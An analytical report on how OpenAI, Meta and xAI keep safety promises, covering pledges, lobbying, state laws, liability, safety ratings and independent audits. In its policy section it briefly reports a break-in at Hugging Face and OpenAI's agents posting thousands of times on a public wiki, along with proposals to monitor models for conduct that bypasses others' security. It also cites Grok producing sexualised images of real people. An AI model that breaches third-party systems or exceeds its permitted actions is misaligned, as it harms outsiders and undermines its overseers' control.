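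Attaullah Baig, a former security manager at WhatsApp, sued Meta in September 2025. He alleged that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to users' data, that WhatsApp was failing to stop the takeover of more than 100,000 accounts a day, and that Meta retaliated after he warned his superiors, including Zuckerberg. Meta said that it had dismissed him for poor performance and that his claims distorted his colleagues' work. It also pointed out that the American workplace-safety agency, which handles such complaints, had rejected his claim of retaliation.

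That ruling supports Meta's explanation for his dismissal. It is much weaker evidence about whether the data was secure, since a company could neglect security and still fire someone for unrelated reasons. Access logs and an independent security audit would be better evidence of that than either side's account of his performance.

### Who reviews a new feature at Meta

For years, Meta's human reviewers could hold up a new feature until its developers dealt with risks to privacy or to users. In May 2025, NPR reported, based on internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these reviews. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision from an AI system. According to the documents, Meta was considering this even for sensitive subjects such as risks to young people. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would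 still judge new and complex ones. In October 2025, Meta laid off some of its risk reviewers.

Automation could improve safety if it frees reviewers from trivial changes. The danger is that risky changes will be classified as low-risk, because the product team supplies the answers used to classify them. Suppose Meta makes 1,000 changes a month and automates 900 of the reviews. If the system wrongly treats 2% of those 900 as harmless, 18 risky changes reach users every month without human review.

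A human reviewer can also notice a risk that the questionnaire does not cover and refuse to sign. To measure what it loses through automation, Meta could have people recheck a random sample of the automated approvals and publish how often they disagree.

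## Voluntary pledges, lobbying and binding law

A company can reorganise its own safety reviews whenever it likes, but breaking a promise made jointly with rivals in front of a government ought to be more embarrassing. AI developers have made three such pledges, at the White House in 2023, at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and at the White House again in September 2026. None of them carries a penalty, so whether anyone can enforce them depends largely on legislators, whom the companies have also lobbied.

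### What each pledge binds a signer to

OpenAI and Meta were among the seven companies that signed the first pledge in July 2023. Its eight commitments included testing models for dangers, protecting model weights (the files that make up a trained model) and publishing each model's abilities and limits. xAI, which Musk announced that month, never signed.

All three companies signed the Seoul commitments, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces. The text contains the strongest promise in any of the pledges. Each company commits to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the risk below them. But each company chooses its own thresholds and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them.

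The third pledge is only 308 words long. Zuckerberg, Musk and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Google, Anthropic and Nvidia, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. President Trump called it morally binding.

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signers among the three | OpenAI, Meta | OpenAI, Meta, xAI | OpenAI, Meta, xAI |
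| Main promise | Eight commitments on testing, security and openness | Set risk thresholds and stop if safeguards cannot keep a model below them | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee |
| Deadline | None for showing results | Publish a framework by February 2025 | None |
| Who learns the results | The public, for some commitments | The public, except for sensitive details | The board committee |
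| Outside checking | No monitoring mechanism | Each company explains what part outsiders play, if any | An auditor, with no rule on who chooses it or what standards apply |
| Penalty | None | None | None |

The Seoul deadline had an effect, since Meta's first framework and xAI's draft both appeared just in time for the next summit. The vaguer parts of the pledge had less effect. Signers promised to give reasons when they changed their approach, but Meta did not explain why it replaced "Stop" in its rules for critical risks. Signers also agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a company has breached its thresholds, but xAI publishes none in its current framework.

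The 2026 accord calls for an independent auditor, which none of the companies' own frameworks commits to. Zuckerberg wrote that it "should give people more confidence", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). However, the auditor reports to the company's board, so the public may never learn the findings. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) pointed out that the accord does not settle who will choose the auditors. An independent committee of directors is hard to imagine at SpaceX, where Musk can choose most of the board. KSL reported that the White House did not directly answer when asked how it would monitor the companies.

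### Did the companies keep the 2023 commitments?

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed the commitments by July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has an outside team attack its models to find weaknesses. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest.

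OpenAI came first with 25 of 30 points, or 83.3%. Meta scored 66.7%, and the average was 53%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of them, including Meta, scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results. Its other figures support the lower number. Three companies met two of the three indicators, which leaves two that can have met only one:

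(3 × 2 + 2 × 1) ÷ (16 × 3) = 8 ÷ 48 ≈ 17%

The next weakest area, at 34.4%, was rewarding outsiders who report flaws. This is more surprising, because these rewards work only if people know about them.

The study measures disclosure, so a company that guards its weights well and says nothing about it scores zero. Secrecy about weight security can be sensible, since details of the defences might help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points for weight security, so companies can evidently disclose something about it.

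Scores can also be too generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them. In early 2024, within the period they covered, Meta's staff were objecting internally to romance chatbots that minors could use, but public documents could not have revealed this.

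The scores also do not show that the pledge changed anything. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which it had commercial reasons to do anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges define what counts as fulfilment and require a public progress report, for example after six months, but the 2026 accord does neither.

### OpenAI's changing position on California's laws

The California bill SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut a model down. It would also have let the state sue over severe harm. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that Congress should make such rules. Meta objected that the bill would discourage companies from releasing model weights, because a developer might be held liable for what others did with altered copies. Musk endorsed the bill, although it would probably have covered xAI's future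 models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because it singled out models by their cost and size rather than by how people used them.

These objections had merit, though they also suited the companies. A developer cannot recall weights it has published. Federal agencies know more about weapons than a state does, and complying with 50 different laws would be expensive. Opposing one bill therefore doesn't show that a company opposes regulation. Whether the company supports a workable alternative is better evidence of its position.

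In 2025, OpenAI proposed a weak alternative to complying directly with state rules. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, made the proposal in an August letter to Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). California would treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency, according to PYMNTS. This would have avoided duplicate paperwork, but a federal agreement might have required much less than California did.

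Accounts differ on whether OpenAI opposed SB 53, the narrower bill that Newsom signed the following month. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, describes it as a law the company "once fought". Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente* (2026) notes that the letter never mentioned SB 53 and describes a change of emphasis. By September 2026, Lehane wrote that OpenAI "has supported" the law, omitting the company's attempt in the letter to replace state compliance with something else.

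The break-in at Hugging Face exposed a gap in SB 53, because it triggered no duty under the law. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. That narrow definition would probably not cover the thousands of posts that OpenAI's agents left on a public wiki.

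An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) suggested that preventing an AI disaster may be only part of OpenAI's motive. The company had already expanded its monitoring by then, so a legal requirement would burden it less than rivals that still had to build theirs. But the law would also stop OpenAI from later dropping its monitoring to free up computing power, an option that a company concerned only with appearances would want to keep.

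In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) endorsed four more California bills and called for mandatory national rules, including shared standards for when development should slow or stop. One, SB 1119, would place a real burden on OpenAI by requiring age assurance and independent audits for chatbots that act as companions to children. Another, AB 1864, would mainly bind companies that make synthetic DNA. All four had already passed the legislature, so OpenAI's support could influence only the governor's decision. Lehane admitted that OpenAI had not endorsed some of them before and attributed the change to a recent jump in AI capabilities.

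OpenAI's support for mandatory third-party audits in Illinois is the best evidence of a change. Auditors could find that the company was breaking its own rules, and it could not drop the requirement as it could drop an auditor it had hired voluntarily. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said he was pleasantly surprised, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*.

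### One national rule

The industry's main federal aim has been pre-emption, a national law that overrides state laws. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz tried to add a pre-emption clause to a budget bill, but Congress removed it. Trump then ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over AI laws it considered excessive, according to Common Dreams' *‘What Oligarchy Looks Like’* (2026).

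OpenAI also wants a national standard, but through what Lehane calls "reverse federalism", in which states first adopt similar laws and Congress then builds on them. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint proposed writing recent state laws into a federal framework, according to Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology. The company's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) named California, New York and Illinois as the start of a common baseline. "A single national rule" can therefore mean a strict law or almost no law. Comparing a proposal with the state laws it would replace shows how strict it is.

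### Where the money went

Supporters of a lighter national rule have done much of their campaigning through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. One, Leading the Future, planned to spend up to $125 million on candidates who favour a single national approach, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

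| Donor | Recipient | Amount | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Its own super PACs for state elections | $65 million | It took back $25 million in October 2026 |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million | They dropped a second gift of $25 million |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | MAGA Inc., which supports Trump | $25 million | |
| A group of OpenAI employees | Guardrails Alliance, a rival of Leading the Future | Over $200,000 pledged | |

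Freeman (2026), in *Meta Funnels $65M Into California Super PACs to Boost Tech-Friendly Candidates*, reported that Meta set up its first two political groups while warning that California was considering burdensome technology bills. Only $20 million of the $65 million was specifically for California. The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians* described two more groups, one for each party, and spending in Texas and Illinois. Meta earns about $65 million in two and a quarter hours, but that is a lot of money in a state race. Anastasakos (2026), in *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*, reported the partial refund shortly before the November elections.

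The Independent reported the Brockmans' gift to MAGA Inc. in *Trump-affiliated super PAC saw lots of first-time donors giving $1m*. Brockman said he had given to Leading the Future in a personal capacity, and OpenAI wrote that no outside political group represents its views. Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, reports that some OpenAI employees saw the gift as an attempt by the company's leadership to block regulation. In June 2026, Brockman told staff that the super PAC had become a distraction and that he had no plans to give more.

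A personal donation doesn't establish a company's policy, but Brockman is OpenAI's president and signed the White House accord on its behalf. While OpenAI was beginning to support state laws, Leading the Future, which he had helped to fund, was attacking Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored one of them, New York's RAISE Act. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Leading the Future and Public First, a rival network that favours tighter rules, spent $21.3 million for or against Bores. *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (Scripps News) found that one committee, funded mostly by Leading the Future, spent over $8 million against him. Bores lost the primary.

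Some of the advertisements did not tell voters that AI regulation was at stake. They attacked Bores over his past job at the data company Palantir, although one of Palantir's founders was among Leading the Future's backers. The group had planned from the start to campaign on subjects that appealed to voters, even if that meant never mentioning AI. Such tactics are legal and common. Company money also supports the other side, as OpenAI's competitor Anthropic has given millions to Public First's associated nonprofit. But an honest objection to a safety law is harder to recognise when the advertisements don't state it.

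AI executives have also given more than $220 million to Trump's super PAC and other projects linked to him, according to a count by the advocacy group Public Citizen reported in Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*. The count covers the whole industry, so it is weak evidence about any one company. Spending also doesn't guarantee results, since most Republicans whom the AI super PACs backed in November lost, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

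### How state law changes a promise

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and report critical incidents to the state. It also protects whistleblowers. A developer can still rewrite its framework, but it now breaks the law if it doesn't follow the one it has published.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and imposes similar duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits, the first such rule in any state, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar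 on Frontier AI* (2026).

A short deadline helps only if the law covers the incident. OpenAI took more than 15 days to disclose three of the five incidents whose discovery and disclosure dates are known, and it disclosed only one within 72 hours. These laws may not cover such incidents, so the delays would not necessarily have broken them.

The fines are small compared with the companies' revenue. New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation, and SB 53 allows up to $1 million for each violation. Meta takes in that much about every two minutes and SpaceX every nine, while OpenAI took 26 minutes at its 2025 pace. For the smallest developer the New York law covers, the fine would be only 0.2% of a year's revenue. If the fine were a company's only loss, delaying a major launch to avoid it would not be worthwhile, even if the violation were certain to be detected.

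A violation can cost a company more than the fine, though, because it creates a public finding that customers, investors and people suing the company can use. Several violations can add up. Audits make such findings more likely and produce evidence for other cases.

These laws also give companies a reason to publish fewer commitments that outsiders can check, because a company must follow whatever it publishes. xAI removed the numerical limits from its framework six months after SB 53 took effect. Nothing shows that the law was the reason, but the new version is much easier to obey. To stop companies from weakening their commitments, a law would have to set minimum standards for frameworks.

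### When a false reassurance breaks the law

Consumer law can make a voluntary promise risky to break. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices, and states have similar laws. If a company says that an independent auditor checks its models when no auditor exists, the regulator only has to show that the claim misled people about something important, not that the company had a duty to hire an auditor.

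Virginia is using this kind of law against X over its statements about Grok, and Meta's judgment with the states specifically forbids misleading safety claims. SB 53 also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. After the White House lunch in September 2026, the FTC announced an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over possible dangers to consumers, KSL reported. The FTC's chairman also sits on the task force Trump created to keep the United States dominant in AI, so it is unclear how hard the agency will press the companies.

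Deception law works best on precise claims, so a company that publishes a detailed promise and breaks it can be punished, while one that stayed vague or said nothing can escape punishment.

### Strict liability

Some people want companies to pay for the harm they cause, whatever they promised. Under strict liability, someone who causes harm is responsible even without negligence or bad intent. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea*, compares it to the rule in many places that a tiger's owner is liable for any injury it causes, however strong the cage. He links the growing interest to the year's incidents with AI agents and to the companies' own warnings that worse may come.

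The economic case rests on who knows what. Under negligence law, victims must prove that a developer was careless, but the evidence is mostly inside the company. Take an invented safeguard that costs $30 million and cuts the chance of a $1 billion accident from 5% to 1%. It is worth buying, since it reduces the expected harm by $40 million. If victims can prove carelessness only a quarter of the time, leaving the safeguard out costs the company an expected

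0.05 × $1 billion × 0.25 = $12.5 million

so it saves money by doing without. Under strict liability it would bear the full harm either way, $50 million without the safeguard and $10 million with it, and would buy it. No regulator has to know that the safeguard exists.

Kahn summarizes three objections to strict liability: it might not work, could curtail open-source AI, and might push developers into their customers' businesses. The first is serious for the worst harms. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so once damages are large enough to bankrupt it, larger damages add little deterrence. Compulsory insurance could help, but insurers would struggle to price an event that has never happened. Even under strict liability, victims would have to prove that the model caused the harm, which is difficult when a person acted on its advice.

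The concern about open models resembles Meta's objection to SB 1047. A developer that publishes its weights cannot monitor users or withdraw the model, so liability might lead it to stop publishing, and researchers and small companies would lose access. A legislature could limit liability for altered copies, but that would also protect a developer whose safeguards were easy to remove. If a developer must pay for mistakes a hospital makes with its model, it may prefer to sell the medical service itself and control how people use it. That could make the service safer, but it could also give a few AI companies control of more of the economy.

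## How outside ratings grade the companies

Courts can take years to establish how a company behaved, so customers, investors and journalists often turn to outside ratings. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI and other technologies, publishes a widely reported rating of AI developers. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, gave OpenAI a C, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+.

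### From evidence to a grade

The index covers nine developers and has 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing. Each indicator covers a narrow topic, such as whether a company pays outsiders who find safety flaws in its models.

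The institute's staff collected public documents, test results and news reports up to 3 June 2026. They also sent each company a survey of 35 questions on matters that companies rarely disclose. OpenAI and Meta answered it, but xAI did not. Seven experts on AI and its governance then read the evidence and graded the companies in the domains they knew best, weighting each indicator as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain scores. An A is worth 4 points, a B 3, a C 2, a D 1 and an F 0, and a plus or minus changes the value by 0.3.

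Because of the June cut-off, the grades leave out the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's cancelled launch and its firing of safety staff, Meta's judgment with the states, and xAI's removal of numerical limits from its framework.

| Domain | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | C+ | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | F | F |
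| Governance and accountability | C | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B- | D+ | D |
| Overall | C (2.28) | D+ (1.32) | F (0.65) |

Two reviewers thought OpenAI tested for the broadest range of risks. Reviewers objected that its leadership can override the Safety Advisory Group, criticised its shifting positions on state laws, and cited the Raine lawsuit under current harms. On existential safety, they found that even the three leading developers had "no explicit safety strategy".

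Reviewers praised Meta's "strong threat modeling", its analysis of how a model could contribute to a disaster, but found its framework inadequate on chemical and biological risks. They thought its whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but that Meta had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a critic. One reviewer saw "gaping holes" in xAI's testing, including a lack of data on whether its models can do AI research. Reviewers also cited Grok's digital undressing of people, including minors, and the institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

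Small differences in the scores can change a letter. OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 in December 2025 to 2.28, which cost it a C+ because that grade starts at 2.3. (The institute's report gives OpenAI a C in its scorecard and a C+ in its text.) Even if all seven reviewers had graded a domain, one of them raising OpenAI by a full letter there would have added

1 ÷ (7 × 6) ≈ 0.024

to its overall score, probably enough to restore the C+. The gap of almost a full point between OpenAI and Meta is much harder to attribute to one reviewer's opinion.

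### How an average hides a failing grade

Meta's D+ suggests a company that is weak but passing, although it failed existential safety. Converting its six letters into points, in the order of the table, gives

(1.3 + 0.7 + 1.7 + 0 + 1.3 + 1.3) ÷ 6 = 1.05

A company with a D in every domain would score 1.00, almost the same, without failing anything. (Meta's published score of 1.32 is higher because the letters round the reviewers' averages down.)

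Each domain counts for a sixth of the total, so a company can also make up for a failure in one with progress in another. If Meta raised its information sharing grade from D+ to C+, its overall score would rise by about 0.17, the same as if it raised existential safety from F to D. Publishing more documents is much easier than working out how to control AI that exceeds human abilities, so it is the obvious first step for a company that wants a better grade. For a reader worried about a particular danger, the grade for that domain is a better guide than the average.

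### The three companies since 2024

The scores below come from the four editions to date of the Future of Life Institute's index: *AI Safety Index 2024*, *AI Safety Index* (July 2025), *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) and the 2026 edition. The count of 42 indicators comes from Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*.

| Edition | Indicators | Companies graded | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
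|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 42 | 6 | D+ (1.32) | F (0.65) | D- (0.75) |
| July 2025 | 33 | 7 | C (2.10) | D (1.06) | D (1.23) |
| December 2025 | 35 | 8 | C+ (2.31) | D (1.10) | D (1.17) |
| July 2026 | 37 | 9 | C (2.28) | D+ (1.32) | F (0.65) |

The rise in grades between the first two editions is hard to interpret because the institute changed many of the indicators. OpenAI's grade for its safety framework rose from D- in 2024 to C+ a year later, although in between it had dropped persuasion from the framework and added the clause that lets it relax safeguards if a rival does. Higher grades for Meta and xAI were better justified, since neither had published a framework at the time of the first edition.

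The last two editions are easier to compare because the institute kept the 35 indicators from December 2025 and added two on major incidents and military use, both under current harms. Two of the eight reviewers left and one joined.

Over those seven months, Meta's grade for current harms fell from D+ to D-, but its grades for its framework, governance and information sharing all rose. It had published a fuller framework and a long safety report on Muse Spark, and it had answered the survey. In December it had been the only one of five American companies not to answer, according to *It’s ‘kind of jarring’* (Kulp, 2025).

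xAI stopped answering the survey, and its grade for information sharing fell from C to D. Its governance grade fell from D to F. The undressing scandal happened between the two editions, but it cannot have done much damage through the domain where it most obviously belongs. xAI already had an F for current harms in December, so even a drop to zero there would have cost it at most 0.12 of the 0.52 points it lost overall. Documents and answers to questions thus contributed more than the record of harm to Meta's overtaking xAI.

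### Two other ratings

Transparency indices measure how much a company discloses, whether or not the information is reassuring. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, covering topics such as training data, computing power, testing and the effects of models once people use them. The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI tied for last place with a score of 14. OpenAI and Meta were in a middle group that averaged 36.

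Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that Meta's score fell 29 points in a year and OpenAI's fell 14. Stricter indicators account for some of the decline, but Wan and colleagues also found companies withholding information they had once published. Scores also depend on effort, since companies that prepare their own reports for the index score considerably higher. OpenAI and Meta prepared theirs, but the researchers had to gather xAI's information themselves.

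The non-profit SaferAI rates the wording of safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, and the median was 18%. A developer that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would reach 51%, so companies could fix much of the shortfall with practices that already exist in their young industry.

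In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute graded the companies using SaferAI's criteria, and their order changed with the topic. Its score sheet *Risk Identification* (2025) gave Meta 33%, OpenAI 27% and xAI 5%, while *Risk Governance* (2025) gave OpenAI 38%, xAI 23% and Meta 15%.

The latest safety and transparency indices both put OpenAI ahead of Meta and Meta ahead of xAI. The study of the 2023 White House commitments also put OpenAI ahead of Meta. All these ratings draw heavily on the same public documents, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If a company's documents give a false picture, every rating can be wrong in the same direction.

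The indices differ most on openness. In 2023, Meta had the highest score in the transparency index among the six companies that all three editions cover. A year later, it had the lowest grade in the safety index. Meta published the weights of its models, and developers that did so also tended to disclose more about how they built them. In December 2025, the safety index included a recommendation that Meta be more cautious about releasing weights. Releasing weights can therefore raise a company's transparency score while lowering its safety grade.

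### Objections to the safety index

Experts can grade a written policy by reading it, but evidence of what a company does is harder to find. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) gave xAI 57% for setting a limit on acceptable risk, the highest of the five companies' scores. OpenAI got 16% and Anthropic 7%. At the time, xAI's framework was a draft that, read literally, did not apply to Grok 3 or Grok 4.

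The institute says it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume official reports are true. But it also uses safety benchmarks, press investigations and, since 2026, an indicator on major incidents. Reviewers held xAI's conduct against the company, for example. Because the weights aren't fixed, though, readers cannot work out how much conduct counted compared with paperwork.

Openness can also lower a company's grade. OpenAI was the only developer to disclose how its external testing relates to internal use of its models, and it admitted that some of this testing finished only after broad internal use had begun. The institute sensibly told it to evaluate the risks earlier. A rival that tested just as late could avoid that criticism by not disclosing it. On whistleblowing, the reviewers disagreed about how to treat a lack of information. Some found little to grade, while others noted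 that nobody had reported any retaliation. But disclosure can raise a grade too, because answering the institute's survey is one of the ten indicators for information sharing.

The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential. A domain grade of C could mean that everyone chose a C, or that half the panel gave an A and the other half an F:

(4 + 0) ÷ 2 = 2

Confidentiality may help reviewers grade powerful companies frankly. Publishing the range of grades without the reviewers' names would keep that benefit and show readers how much the panel agreed.

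Another reason for caution is that the institute campaigns on some of the issues it grades. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* notes, alongside Cumming (2025), that the institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in February 2026. The institute also recruited signatories for a statement against developing superintelligence, and one of its indicators records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit such development until scientists agree that it is safe. Another indicator grades companies' positions on AI laws, and one reviewer, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, which advocates such laws.

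The institute answers that outside volunteers set the grades, and that it chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. It publishes the evidence they saw, so a company can point to mistakes. It also says openly, in its two-page summary of the *AI Safety Index* (2026), that it wants to create "reputational pressure". Max Tegmark, its president, told Kulp that companies had begun to take the index more seriously, citing Google's greater openness about its whistleblower policy.

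A panel that worries about catastrophe will probably grade every developer more harshly than one that considers it unlikely, so the order of the companies is more reliable than their letter grades. Even the order could change if the panel cared less about existential safety, but OpenAI would still rank first among these three because it has the best grade in every domain.

The French developer Mistral, which came last in 2026, told AFP that the framework did not suit its approach of letting people download and modify its models. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Tegmark said the institute had contacted Mistral many times without getting a survey response. The lack of a response may explain gaps in the evidence, but it doesn't answer Mistral's objection. That objection is reasonable for safeguards that users can remove from a downloaded model, but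 much weaker for whistleblower protection, which any employer can offer.

The index's largest gap for Meta and X is social media. It has no indicator for whether a feed keeps children awake or how long a platform takes to deal with terrorist posts. One reviewer mentioned the $375 million jury penalty against Meta over children's safety, so such harms can influence a grade, but not systematically. A parent deciding about Instagram will learn little from Meta's D-. The institute accepts that its measure of current harms is incomplete and plans to broaden it.

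### What each kind of evidence can prove

Judging whether a company keeps its promises requires more than documents. The table ranks the available evidence on this question from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Company statements and policies | What the company promised | Whether it acts accordingly |
| 2. The company's own test results | How a product did on the tests it chose to publish | Results it left out, and use outside the test |
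| 3. Ratings based on documents | How companies' promises and disclosures compare | Whether the documents are accurate |
| 4. Leaks, staff accounts and court records | What particular people knew or decided | Whether someone selected them to fit a case |
| 5. Outside tests of public products | That a failure can happen | How often users meet it, and what unreleased models do |
| 6. Data that a regulator or court demands | What happened across a whole service, on common definitions | Harm the company never recorded |
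| 7. An independent audit with access to records, staff and systems | Whether the company follows its own rules, including out of public view | Anything beyond the auditor's remit |

The ranking reflects general reliability, so lower-ranked evidence can still settle a particular question. Reporters needed only a few dozen prompts to show that Grok still made sexualised images of real people, though a few dozen refusals would not have shown that it had stopped. One internal email can prove that an executive received a warning, which an audit limited to test results might miss.

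Access matters most for checking claims about things the public never sees, such as an unreleased model or an overruled objection. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that publishing more cannot replace audits, because developers have good reasons to keep many details secret and outsiders need expertise to interpret them. They propose letting auditors examine model internals, training processes and governance records, and interview staff.

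Brundage and colleagues also define four levels of assurance. At level 1, the best that outside assessors now achieve, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them, and their conclusions mostly cover a particular system. At level 2, which the paper recommends as the near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more private information and examine the whole company. At level 4, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI developers, so they have an interest in more auditing. But there is independent evidence that assessors need private records, because Hugging Face's logs and the warnings inside OpenAI would not have appeared in any survey of public policies before the break-in.

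Developers often object that giving auditors access would expose trade secrets. A pilot by AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, suggests a partial answer. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure computing environment that kept the model's weights and the test questions confidential. Both sides could approve the code before the encrypted material went in, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. This method can keep a model test confidential, but an auditor investigating why managers ignored an alarm still has to read their messages and talk to them.

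An audit can also go out of date within weeks if the company changes its model or safeguards. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and rules to stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors.

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. A developer could meet that deadline with an auditor who reads only its policies and a few test reports, but this would add little to the existing ratings. If auditors can interview staff and examine rejected safety recommendations, they could find out whether the company follows its policies when doing so would delay a launch.
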